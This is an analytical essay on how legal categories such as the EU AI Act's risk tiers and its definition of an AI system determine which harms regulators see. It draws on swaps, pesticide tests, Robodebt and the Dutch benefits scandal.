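# How the categories used to classify AI systems shape which risks regulators notice

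## What a regulatory category does to what a regulator can see

A regulatory category is a class in a law, a technical standard or an official form that determines which rules apply to something. Drug law separates medicines from food supplements, and tax law separates employees from contractors. Laws on artificial intelligence now separate "high-risk AI systems" from other software, and "general-purpose AI models", such as the large language models behind ChatGPT or Gemini, from the products that companies build on them. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, has the most explicit set of these categories. Under it, a company whose program ranks job applicants will have to keep documentation for the authorities and report serious incidents to them, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A company that sells much the same program to rank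 sales leads will not.

Regulators mostly know what others are required to tell them. No authority has the staff to inspect every AI system in use, or even a list of them all. Categories address this by setting in advance which firms must file papers, which office receives them and what information they must contain. Officials can learn of a harm within the category through these filings, but a harm outside it has to reach them some other way, such as through a journalist, a lawsuit or a complaint, and may not reach them at all.

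The AI Act provides little evidence yet of how strong this effect is. Its rules for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. But sociologists and historians have studied the same effect for decades in medicine, chemical safety and finance.

### Categories that nobody notices

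The standard account is *Sorting Things Out*, by the information systems scholars Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star (1999). It starts with ordinary things such as the codes in a building permit, the wiring in a wall, and the shelf where a family keeps medicines away from children. People argue about a classification while they are making it. Then others build forms, software and habits on top of it, and after a while they use it without noticing that anybody chose it. They notice it again when it breaks down or someone contests it, but by then changing it is slow and expensive because so much else depends on it. People can also use a classification without believing in it. Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists use the terms of their diagnostic manual with each other and with their accounting departments, though they often don't believe in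 the categories.

Bowker and Star's second claim is that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". When American immigration officials sorted would-be residents by origin, the resulting quotas favoured affluent people from northern and western Europe over poor people from Africa or South America. When schools sort pupils by standardised tests, they value the skills the tests measure and do not record others. Bowker and Star call this effect inescapable, even with better design. They also call it "not bad, but dangerous", meaning that categorising is an ethical choice even when it looks like routine administration.

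The third claim is that officials can know almost nothing about the cases that don't fit their categories, even when they know how many there are. Every classification needs somewhere to put these cases, which Bowker and Star call the residual category. The International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to code causes of death, has many codes that end in "not elsewhere classified". A death under such a code still adds one to the total, but a statistician can't tell from the data whether those deaths have anything in common. Often, as with software outside the AI Act's high-risk class, officials don't have a count either.

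Being visible also has drawbacks. The book describes the Nursing Interventions Classification, a catalogue of nursing tasks that includes "Humor", "Spiritual Support" and checking emergency carts. Nurses wanted this work to appear in hospital records, which had mostly left it out. But once a task has a code, a manager can time it and cut it. A company that resists a high-risk label has a similar worry, which is not always a pretext.

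In *Categorical Work and Boundary Infrastructures*, the ninth chapter of the same book, Bowker and Star trace categories to daily work in modern bureaucracies and to conflicts between groups over what the categories should mean. This makes a category partly a product of lobbying, so the two cannot be cleanly separated as explanations for what regulators miss. Bowker and Star's historical case studies can show how a classification hid something, but they do not measure how much a given regulator misses because of its categories.

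### Instruments, and people who react

What an inspector can detect depends on categories, but also on instruments and on rules about which readings matter. The historian Michelle Murphy uses the term "regime of perceptibility" for the whole arrangement of instruments, rules and habits that makes some harms detectable and others not. In *Sick Building Syndrome and the Problem of Uncertainty*, Murphy (2006) developed the idea from the complaints of American office workers, most of them women, who had headaches, rashes and immune disorders and blamed the air at work. Federal investigators took measurements and could detect no chemical cause. Their methods came largely from factories, where a worker might breathe a lot of one substance, whereas an office had small amounts of many, from carpet, ink, adhesive and solvents, and each could be below its limit.

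Murphy's history compares several traditions, including ventilation engineering, toxicology and feminist activism, and follows how each made exposures, in the publisher's words, "perceptible or imperceptible, existent or nonexistent". It does not settle whether the chemicals made the workers ill. Scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found themselves in the workers' position when they tried to get their own headquarters recognised as a sick building.

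*A Taxonomy of Unformed Objects* (Discard Studies, 2014) lists the dose-response curve as an example of how a way of sensing the world keeps people from perceiving some things. Toxicologists use the curve to show how one chosen reaction changes with the amount of one chosen substance. If a mixture causes the damage, or the damage is a reaction that nobody chose to measure, the curve stays flat and the substance appears safe.

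Who reports a problem also affects whether regulators notice it. *A Cloud over History* (Mitman, Murphy and Sellers, 2004) describes the Asian Brown Cloud, a layer of pollution about two miles thick over southern Asia. It became an international problem in August 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme published the findings of 200 scientists who had originally set out to study climate. Long before that, mothers in Bombay had been bringing gasping children to hospital on hazy days, but the hospitals received these reports one child at a time, and no office was responsible for combining them.

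The last concept is the looping effect, which the philosopher Ian Hacking describes in *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books. He calls people "moving targets" because classifying them changes them, and the change then alters the classification. His example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. The new symptoms went into the standard description, therapists began to draw out more personalities, and patients learned from clinics and television what the condition was like. Hacking counts five things that interact in such a case: the classification, the people, the institutions, the knowledge and the experts.

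This loop does not carry over directly to products. Lambert, in *Hacking and Human Kinds*, points out that Hacking's subject is rather limited and leaves out artifacts, among other things. A swap contract or a piece of software can't react to how it is classified, but the company that sells it can redesign or relabel it to land in another class. The loop therefore still occurs in regulation, but through firms, which have lawyers and a financial reason to move. That makes it quicker and more deliberate than in the clinical cases Hacking describes.

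### The swaps that fitted no class

The fullest example of a category shaping what regulators did concerns swaps in American finance. Suppose a company owes interest on $100 million at a rate that moves with the market, and would rather pay a fixed rate. It agrees to pay a bank 6 percent a year on $100 million and to receive the market rate on the same sum. If the market rate is 7 percent that year, the bank pays the company the difference, $1 million, and if it is 5 percent, the company pays the bank $1 million. The parties never exchange the $100 million and use it only to calculate the payments. Currency swaps work similarly with debts in two currencies, and became famous through a 1981 deal between IBM and the World Bank.

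American law at the time divided financial contracts among regulators by established types. Bank regulators oversaw loans, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw securities, such as shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversaw futures, which are standardised promises to trade something at a later date and which generally had to trade on an exchange. An interest-rate swap resembled each of these a little. It involved interest like a loan, but nobody lent the principal. It could gain or lose value like a security, but nobody used it to raise capital. It settled in the future like a futures contract, but two parties negotiated its terms privately.

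The classes mattered all the more because the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 relied on them to separate commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. *Derivatives and Deregulation* (Funk and Hirschman, 2014) traces how interest-rate and currency swaps eroded that separation. Commercial banks could deal in swaps because swaps were not securities, and investment banks could because swaps were neither deposits nor loans. Both kinds of firm were soon competing legally for the same customers, while direct attempts in Congress to repeal the separation kept failing. By the time Congress repealed the Act's central provisions in 1999, much of the separation had already gone. Russell Funk concludes in the Carlson School of Management's *Did the Repeal of Glass-Steagall Lead to a Financial Crisis?* that rules nobody updates can end up doing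 the opposite of what their framers intended and can give some groups an unfair advantage.

The gap in oversight also determined what information regulators had. The United States supervised some firms because of the type of institution they were, and some derivatives contracts because of the type of product they were. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Derivatives Regulation* notes that private contracts such as swaps had no product regulator, so a dealer that was not a supervised institution might have no regulator at all. This is useful evidence of the gap because the institute, a free-market think tank, was complaining about legal uncertainty and compliance costs, not seeking more oversight.

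Officials knew about swaps by 1989, when the CFTC issued a policy statement promising to leave most of them alone. One reason was that if a swap counted as a futures contract, trading it off an exchange was illegal and a court might refuse to enforce it. In 1998 the agency's chair, Brooksley Born, asked publicly whether the market needed rules. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC all objected, and in 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which put most swaps between large parties beyond the CFTC's reach. Swaps became a regulated class in American law only in 2010, after the financial crisis, with a duty to report trades to a central data store.

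This history leaves considerable room for rival explanations. Awrey, in a paper on the same market from 1974 onwards, attributes much of the outcome to a widespread belief that markets correct themselves. Hans Trees, in a doctoral thesis at Durham University, tests interest groups, ideas, the courts and the regulators' own legal powers as explanations for five episodes of deregulation, three of them from the end of Glass–Steagall. Funk and Hirschman study a single case without a comparison, so their history cannot be used to measure how much each cause contributed. It can establish a mechanism and an order of events, and the order helps show which explanation fits each period. In the early 1980s nobody had decided to exempt swaps, and their failure to fit any regulatory category best explains why no agency took charge. From 1989 officials knew about the gap and chose to keep it. Ideology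 and industry pressure explain more in those years, although they did not need to be as strong, because leaving a gap in place takes less political effort than removing a rule.

### The bee tests that counted deaths

Unlike swaps, pesticides had a class, but the test that decided membership missed some harms. When a new insecticide came up for approval in the United States, the evidence about honeybees came from a test of acute toxicity, which measures how large a dose kills the insects within a short period. Many newer insecticides reach bees in small amounts over weeks, through pollen and nectar. A count of dead bees after two days misses "sublethal" effects, those short of death, such as a bee getting lost on the way home or a colony slowly weakening.

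Durant (2020) describes in *Ignorance loops* how, until 2016, the EPA asked manufacturers only for the acute toxicity figure. Many products with sublethal effects therefore carried no bee-toxic label, and farmers could spray them without penalty while hives stood in the orchard. In California, state and county officials typically investigated a bee kill only if a labelled product had caused it, so nobody collected data on the others. Beekeepers saw that reporting losses accomplished nothing and reported fewer of them. The official record then contained little sign of a problem, which removed one reason to change the test. Durant calls this cycle an ignorance loop. It resembles Hacking's loop, except that the reaction comes from the people who might have supplied the missing evidence rather than from the things being classified.

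Daniel Kleinman and Sainath Suryanarayanan, the sociologists who did most to establish the case, argued in 2012 that the norms of insect toxicology favour some measurements over others, so careful scientists following them can produce ignorance. Because their argument is about what counts as evidence, it cannot show that sublethal poisoning caused the colony losses that American beekeepers began to report in the 2000s. There was also good evidence for other causes, including parasites and viruses.

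Besides the test itself, there are several other possible explanations. Kleinman and Suryanarayanan (2022), in *Ignorance and Industry*, look at how the manufacturer Bayer helped keep the role of its insecticides uncertain, partly by using the norms of toxicology to discredit what beekeepers had seen. An essay in Limn's *Sentinel Devices* issue points out that even entomologists find it hard to define a healthy colony, so there is no firm baseline from which to measure harm. A third explanation is the burden of proof. As The Conversation's *Sometimes science can't see the wood for the bees* recounts, the American and British governments wanted proof against a specific toxin before withdrawing it, while the EU acted on reasonable suspicion. All three had much the same science, so a different standard of proof can lead to action even when the tests have not changed.

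Industry influence is hard to separate from test design, though, because test protocols are among the places where influence is most useful to a firm. Berardi (2025), in a talk for a network of scientists critical of the industry, argues that EU guidance documents on pesticides still define what counts as valid data, and that the current bee tests rest on the work of an expert group with many conflicts of interest. This accusation comes from one side and needs independent support, but it is plausible that a firm that helps write a protocol does not have to lobby over each product afterwards.

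Regulators would probably blame a lack of staff first. That surely explains why California's inspectors visited few orchards, but not why the visits followed the label, when inspectors could as easily have gone where beekeepers reported the largest losses. Within the limits set by staffing, categories strongly influence what a regulator examines.

### Is this a complaint about regulation as such?

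A sceptic could accept every fact so far and see no problem, since a category is meant to make a regulator attend to some things and ignore others. An office that treated every spreadsheet and spam filter as a possible danger would be overwhelmed with paperwork and would find the dangerous systems later, if at all. Bowker and Star call selection inescapable, and EU law comes close to requiring it. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gustavo Gil Gasiola (2025) explains that any EU law must satisfy the principle of proportionality, under which legislators may impose burdens only where they are necessary. The AI Act defines AI systems broadly enough to include many harmless applications, so its drafters sorted systems by risk to avoid imposing the full set of duties on every maker.

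The reply is right about categories in general, but it does not defend any particular boundary. A risk category is a guess, made before the event, about where harm will occur, which is why Gil Gasiola calls the assessment behind it abstract. Such guesses are reasonable if the regulator can find out when they are wrong. The bee case is troubling because the label determined both what farmers could spray and what inspectors would record, so the evidence that could have corrected the label never accumulated. The swaps case is less troubling in this respect because swaps were a large and well-documented market, and Born could at least ask the question, although she lost the argument. Whether a category does harm by narrowing attention therefore depends heavily on what information still reaches the regulator from outside it.

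Four questions follow for any category in AI law.

- Who has to hand over what information? A class without a reporting duty leaves the regulator dependent on volunteers and the press.
- Which office looks? The CFTC, the SEC and the bank regulators could each regard swaps as somebody else's business.
- Which harms does the rule name? Bee tests named death, and a sublethal effect could be real and common without counting.
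- What falls into the remainder, and does anybody describe or count it?

The questions can have different answers for the same class of systems. A law may clearly name a harm but give no office the power to ask about it. Regulators may also collect large files on systems with a form that leaves out those systems' worst effects.

### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. Its proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. The Parliament and the Council of member governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act sorts by capability. The 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were late. One of these standards had appeared by October 2026. The amended Act has five parts, whose dates come from the European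 Parliament's timeline.

| Class | What places something in it | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A match with a short list, such as social scoring | A ban, with exceptions | February 2025; bans added in 2026, from December 2026 |
| High-risk AI systems | A safety role in certain regulated products, or a use listed in the Act's Annex III | Risk management, documentation, incident reports | December 2027 for Annex III uses; August 2028 for products |
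| Systems with transparency duties only | Certain functions, such as chatting with people or generating images | Disclosure that a machine is involved | August 2026, with a delay to December 2026 for some older generators |
| All other AI systems | No match with any of the above | No specific duties | Not applicable |
| General-purpose AI models | Ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Documentation, and further duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025 |

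The Commission draws the first four as a pyramid, with unacceptable risk at the top, followed by high, limited and minimal risk. Law journals have widely copied the picture, and the Parliament's research service still printed a version of it in October 2026. Gil Gasiola objects that the pyramid gets the law wrong in ways that affect which rules a company follows.

Transparency duties apply alongside the risk levels, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be a high-risk system and also have to disclose that it is a machine. The pyramid implies instead that each system sits on only one level. A company that read "limited risk" as a level of its own might conclude that disclosure was all the rules required.

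The pyramid also leaves out a level. Some systems operate in a sensitive area listed in Annex III but pose no significant risk, and the Act gives these their own subset of rules. Gil Gasiola calls this level "non-high risk" and argues that it needs separate recognition. The pyramid can only place these systems at the base, alongside systems that operate outside the listed areas. Yet these are the borderline cases, where a wrong classification is most likely and an authority would have most reason to look.

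The prohibitions at the top of the pyramid have exceptions. Some exist because legislators weighed a danger against another interest. Police, for example, may use live facial recognition in public places under strict conditions for a few purposes, such as searching for a missing person. Other exceptions cover forms of a practice that do not carry the excessive risk that justified the ban. A system exempted from a prohibition still has to be classified and may well be high-risk, but a pyramid with a sharply separated top tier cannot show that. Gil Gasiola proposes replacing the pyramid with a diagram of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the thing is an AI system, so that readers have to ask about exceptions before arriving at a class.

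The base of the pyramid deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In law it is a residual category for systems that match nothing on the lists. But its label, "minimal risk", sounds like the result of an assessment, as does the Parliament's version, "minimal-to-no risk (not regulated)". Much of what falls there is surely harmless, but nobody has examined these systems one by one. A new kind of use that the drafters did not think of would start out there too, under a label that gives officials no reason to worry.

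General-purpose models do not appear on the pyramid, although most well-known chatbots run on one. A bank's AI loan adviser could fall under two sets of rules. The developer of the underlying model has duties under the chapter on models, which the Commission enforces. The company that turned the model into a tool for judging creditworthiness will have duties under the high-risk rules, which national authorities mostly enforce. If the adviser treats some applicants unfairly, the cause may lie in the model, the bank's tool or the way the two work together, and the files that might show which are in different offices.

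## The definition of an AI system and the software it leaves out

The AI Act's risk classes apply only to software that meets its definition of an "AI system". Other software is outside the Act altogether, not in the minimal-risk class, and an AI authority has no reason to know that it exists.

Article 3(1) of the Act defines "AI system" in one sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that sentence into seven elements. An ordinary payroll program, which calculates net pay from a tax formula, shows how much each element excludes.

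| Element | What it requires | Does the payroll program meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | It runs on hardware and software | Yes |
| Autonomy | It can produce an output without full manual control | Probably |
| Adaptiveness | Nothing, since the Act only says a system "may" adapt | Not needed |
| Objectives | It has goals, stated or implied | Yes |
| Inference | It infers from its input how to generate outputs | No |
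| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, a decision on pay |
| Influence | Its outputs can affect a physical or virtual setting | Yes |

The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs a clerk to type in the data still meets the requirement if it then produces the result by itself. The word "infers", which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition", therefore has to separate AI from other software.

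Recital 12, a passage of the Act's preamble, uses "infer" in two senses. When a system is in use, it means obtaining outputs from inputs, which nearly every program does. When developers are building the system, it means deriving a model or algorithm from data or encoded knowledge, and the European Commission gives this stage more weight. A spam filter is an AI system because it learned to recognise spam from emails that people had labelled. AI agents usually qualify too because they contain a trained model, although the Commission confirms that they have no category of their own.

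An early expert system for medical diagnosis also meets the definition, although it learned nothing from data, because it reasons from facts and rules that doctors supplied to a conclusion about a new patient. But the recital excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and doctors wrote the expert system's rules. The expert system must therefore differ from the excluded systems in the engine that combines its rules, but nobody has said how complex that engine must be.

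### From a list of techniques to one verb

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, counted software as AI if developers had used a technique on an attached list and the software produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. It did not require inference. The list included machine learning and logic-based approaches such as expert systems, but also statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Read literally, the definition covered an insurer's regression model and much ordinary data analysis.

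Member governments thought the Commission's definition was too wide. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from November, removed the Commission's sentence and required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling". The stated aim was to exclude traditional software that people do not normally regard as AI. This text kept the list of techniques, but a year later the Council of the EU (2022) cut the list to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, removing statistical methods.

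In the final negotiations, negotiators removed the list from the definition, although Recital 12 still mentions the two remaining families of techniques. According to the Council of the EU (2024), they wanted to align the wording with that of international organisations, notably the OECD. They also told the Commission to write guidelines, which left much of the boundary to be settled later.

The OECD's definition, revised in November 2023, has almost the same core as the Act's, including the verb "infers". A separate sentence says that AI systems differ in autonomy and adaptiveness. The Act puts these two qualities in the definition itself, where they look like tests but exclude very little.

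ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard that two international standards bodies published in 2022, defines an AI system differently, as an engineered system that produces outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, for objectives that people have set. This definition doesn't mention inference, which the standard defines separately as reasoning from known facts or rules to conclusions. By that definition, a program that applies a benefit rule to a claimant's income is inferring. The Commission finds no contradiction between the standard and the Act, but it can do so only because Recital 12 expressly excludes rule-following programs. A company that bases its AI inventory on the ISO vocabulary might therefore list software that the Act does not cover.

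### What the guidelines exclude

The European Commission approved a draft of its guidelines on the definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025 and adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still refer companies to the July text.

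The exclusions fall into four groups. Basic data processing covers software that follows fixed instructions, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month, or a sales dashboard that shows totals without recommending anything. Classical heuristics are rules of thumb, such as those in a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position by a preset formula. Simple prediction covers forecasts such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. The mathematical optimisation group includes machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or shares out a satellite's bandwidth.

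Some of these exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The chess program works by searching, and the Commission elsewhere lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that make something AI. It also concedes that some excluded systems can infer "in a narrow manner" and that some technically use machine learning. It leaves them out partly because they perform no better than a basic statistical rule could, and partly because long-established use suggests that a method is only basic data processing. The Act does not use performance or age as a test.

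The hardest dispute concerns regression, a statistical method that estimates from past cases how much each factor contributes to an outcome. Banks use one form of it, logistic regression, to score borrowers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over whether this belonged in the Act had delayed the guidelines. The draft guidelines came out the next day, with linear and logistic regression named in the paragraph on optimisation.

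Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on a legal blog, notes that insurers and lenders commonly use these methods, so many systems that would have been high-risk could fall outside the Act. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that it and other financial groups helped to move the Commission towards a narrower reading. It describes logistic regression as a traditional "rule-based" model, which is misleading because a computer estimates the equation's weights from data, although people choose its form.

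The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues instead, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), that the same paragraph excludes regression only when it speeds up another calculation. It cites a later paragraph in which the Commission contrasts this kind of tuning with changes to a system's "decision making models". On this reading, a regression that helps decide who gets a benefit would be an AI system. The passages that ICCL criticised in February are still in the July version, so the adopted text did not settle the matter. ICCL's reading fits the Act better, because a regression derives a model from data, which is what Recital 12 means by inferring, but the guidelines are worded loosely enough for a bank to disagree.

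### One fraud check, built three ways

Suppose a welfare office uses a program to pick out claims for investigation. In the simplest version, an official writes a rule that flags any claim where the employer reports at least 10 percent more income than the claimant declared. People chose every part of the rule, so the program is outside the Act.

In the second version, the office takes 50,000 old claims that investigators marked as fraudulent or honest and fits a logistic regression. Suppose the result is a score that starts at −4, with 2 added for an income mismatch and 0.5 for each change of address in the past year. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a score *s* into a probability of fraud. A claimant with a mismatch and two changes of address scores −1, or about 27 percent. A claimant with the same two changes but no mismatch scores −3, or about 5 percent. If the office flags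 everyone above 20 percent, it investigates the first claimant but not the second. ICCL's reading of the definition would make this an AI system, while the financial industry's would exclude it.

The third version trains a larger classifier, perhaps one that combines hundreds of decision trees, on the same 50,000 claims. It is clearly covered, because the Commission's examples of AI include fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. It would also be high-risk. In *Essential Services*, the European Commission's set of examples for companies and authorities, a system that flags benefit applications for a human to check is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

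All three programs could flag many of the same people, and the two that learned from old cases could reproduce the same prejudice if investigators had concentrated on certain neighbourhoods. From December 2027 the office or its supplier will have to document the classifier, register it and report serious incidents. The Act requires none of this for the written rule. Whether it does for the regression depends on a paragraph that lawyers interpret in opposite ways, and in practice the supplier decides first.

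An office could choose the simple rule to avoid paperwork. This would not necessarily be bad, since a claimant's lawyer can read a rule and dispute it, but a rule that is easy to check protects people only if someone checks it.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the strongest test of the exclusion, because simple arithmetic caused great damage. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients reported with their annual income in tax office records. If the two did not match and the person could not produce payslips or other proof, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

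This averaging goes wrong for anyone with irregular work. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. The annual total is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate a debt as if the student had concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. According to the Federal Court in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

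The averaging would not have counted as AI under the EU's definition, because officials wrote the formula and nothing in it came from training or a reasoning engine. Its use would have been covered by the high-risk list, which includes systems for deciding whether authorities reduce or reclaim benefits. If a European government had run the same scheme, the Act would have excluded it solely because of the technique.

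A wider definition might not have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017, more than two years before the government gave it up. There were also many complaints and press reports. Ministers and senior officials mainly lacked the will to act, and a technical file would not have changed that, but a duty to test the system's accuracy before launch would have made the error harder to deny.

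The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a system much more like AI. From 2013 the tax administration used a risk model that learned from earlier applications and scored new ones, and high-scoring applications went to officials for checking. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials applied the law so harshly that a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could lead them to reclaim a whole year's benefit. Tens of thousands of parents faced wrongful demands, often for tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

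The Act's definition would very probably have covered the risk model, because the model derived its scoring from past cases. It would not have covered the rule of reclaiming everything, officials' blacklist of suspected fraudsters, or the courts' long acceptance of the policy. A regulator who examined only the model might have found that it used nationality but missed why being flagged was so ruinous.

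### Too broad, or too narrow

Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition covers almost all software, because it sets no minimum level of autonomy and makes adaptiveness optional. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported the paper. Ebers points out that many of the high-risk duties, such as those on training data and record keeping, respond to problems of machine learning, above all its opacity and unpredictability. Applying them to deterministic programs burdens the software that is easiest to control.

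The later guidelines partly address this complaint by excluding many simple programs. Ebers's point about fit is still a good one, since a rule on the quality of training data can't apply to a formula like Robodebt's, which has no training data. But the argument also depends on predictable systems being less risky, and Robodebt was entirely predictable. It made the same mistake about everyone with uneven earnings, and its reliability let it do so hundreds of thousands of times. A better-fitted law might still cover such systems but with lighter duties, including a test of whether the formula is right.

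In Conventus Law's *EU*, the law firm Linklaters doubts that the boundary between AI and other software matters much in practice. It notes that the Act's main duties attach to a few narrow uses, and argues that technology sophisticated enough for those uses will often be AI beyond dispute, while elsewhere the question is largely academic. The point about other uses is true, since the Commission estimated when preparing the Act that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements. The point about sophisticated technology is weaker. Credit scoring and benefit decisions are on the high-risk list, and organisations in both fields have long relied on regressions and written rules. The doubtful cases therefore include some of the systems that legislators most wanted to watch.

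### The laws that still apply

Software outside the definition is still subject to other law. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, whatever technique it uses. It gives people a right to human intervention and to meaningful information when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing. An automatic debt notice based on averaged income could fall within that rule. In December 2023 the Court of Justice extended the rule to credit scores on which a lender relies heavily, without asking how the credit agency had calculated them. Discrimination law and general administrative law also apply.

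These laws give an affected person grounds for a claim, but regulators learn less from them in advance. Under the GDPR, an organisation keeps its own records of processing and shows them to the data protection authority on request. It has to consult the authority beforehand only when its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. The GDPR has no public register of systems like the one the AI Act creates for high-risk uses. In the Dutch case, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. It had opened its investigation in 2019, after press reports, by which time the model had been scoring families for about six years.

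## The list of high-risk uses

Once a program counts as an AI system, what regulators learn about it depends mainly on the purpose assigned by its provider, the company that puts it on the market. That purpose largely decides whether the AI Act treats the system as high-risk. Legislators first considered several other arrangements, and regulators would have learned more under some of them.

### From five levels to one list

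In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel appointed by the German government, recommended sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm. Systems at the bottom would face no special rules, and those at the top would be illegal. For the levels in between, duties would grow from disclosure to approval before launch and then to continuous supervision through a live connection to the authority. The panel wanted officials to consider the whole setting in which people used a system, so the same software could be on different levels in different settings.

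The European Commission mentioned this scheme in its White Paper on AI in February 2020, but wanted a simpler criterion that everyone could apply. It proposed a single class, "high-risk", with a two-part test. The system had to operate in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use had to be risky too. A hospital's appointment software would meet the first condition but normally not the second, because a fault in it would not be risky enough. The White Paper made exceptions for recruitment and remote biometric identification, which would be high-risk in any sector.

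The formal proposal of April 2021 replaced the sector test with a list of specific uses in eight areas. Every system intended for a listed use would have been high-risk, however small its role. Member governments and the Parliament thought this too strict. In December 2022 the Council proposed leaving out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed that a listed system should be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that believed its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object.

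The final text, agreed in December 2023, has four conditions for exemption, and the provider decides whether its system meets one. The provider must write down its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, but it needs no approval. The Parliament's version would have brought each borderline case to an official before launch. That might have overwhelmed small authorities, and many notices would probably have gone unread for three months, but officials would have regularly received cases where the boundary was in doubt.

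### Two routes into the class

A system can become high-risk through product law or through Annex III. The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety law regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the law must require an independent body to assess the product before sale.

The term "safety component" covers more than alarms and emergency brakes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it may still be a safety component if a fault could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a separate regime and clarified the term. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments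 enter into force*, a component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks. The amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still also covers components whose failure endangers people or property.

Annex III covers stand-alone systems. It is an exhaustive list of particular uses within eight areas, so a system that falls in one of those areas is not covered unless its use is listed. Most of the examples below come from the European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines of May 2026 and from Freshfields.

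| Area | A use in the class | A nearby use outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Finding a person in a crowd by face or gait | Checking that a phone's user is its owner |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in running the electricity supply | A tool that only makes the grid cheaper to run |
| Education | Marking work that counts towards a qualification | Feedback on practice exercises |
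| Employment | Ranking applicants for an employer | Ranking vacancies for a job seeker |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Estimating for the police whether a person will reoffend | An accounting firm's own search for money laundering |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk posed by someone who wants to enter | Verifying a travel document |
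| Justice and elections | Helping a judge apply the law to the facts | Removing names from published judgments |

A system is classed as high-risk based on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so the classification does not depend on whether the system later harms anyone, and an unlisted system does not become high-risk by causing harm.

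Providers could try to avoid high-risk classification by describing their products vaguely, and the European Commission tries to prevent this. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the Commission will assume that its purpose includes high-risk uses, at least where they are feasible and foreseeable. How far this should apply to general-purpose systems is disputed.

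Customers can also change a system's risk class. An employer that uses a general writing assistant to rank job applicants has modified its purpose and takes over the provider's duties. This rule closes a gap in the law, but regulators will hear about the change only if the employer realises that it has become a provider. A personnel manager who pastes 30 CVs into a chatbot may well not realise this.

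### Four ways out

A system with a listed purpose can still fall outside the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3). All four are based on the idea that a system without real influence on a decision is unlikely to do much harm.

| Condition | Example that qualifies | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
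| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding benefit checks that depart from earlier practice | Proposing an outcome in a live case |
| Preparatory task | Giving a caseworker the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide this case |

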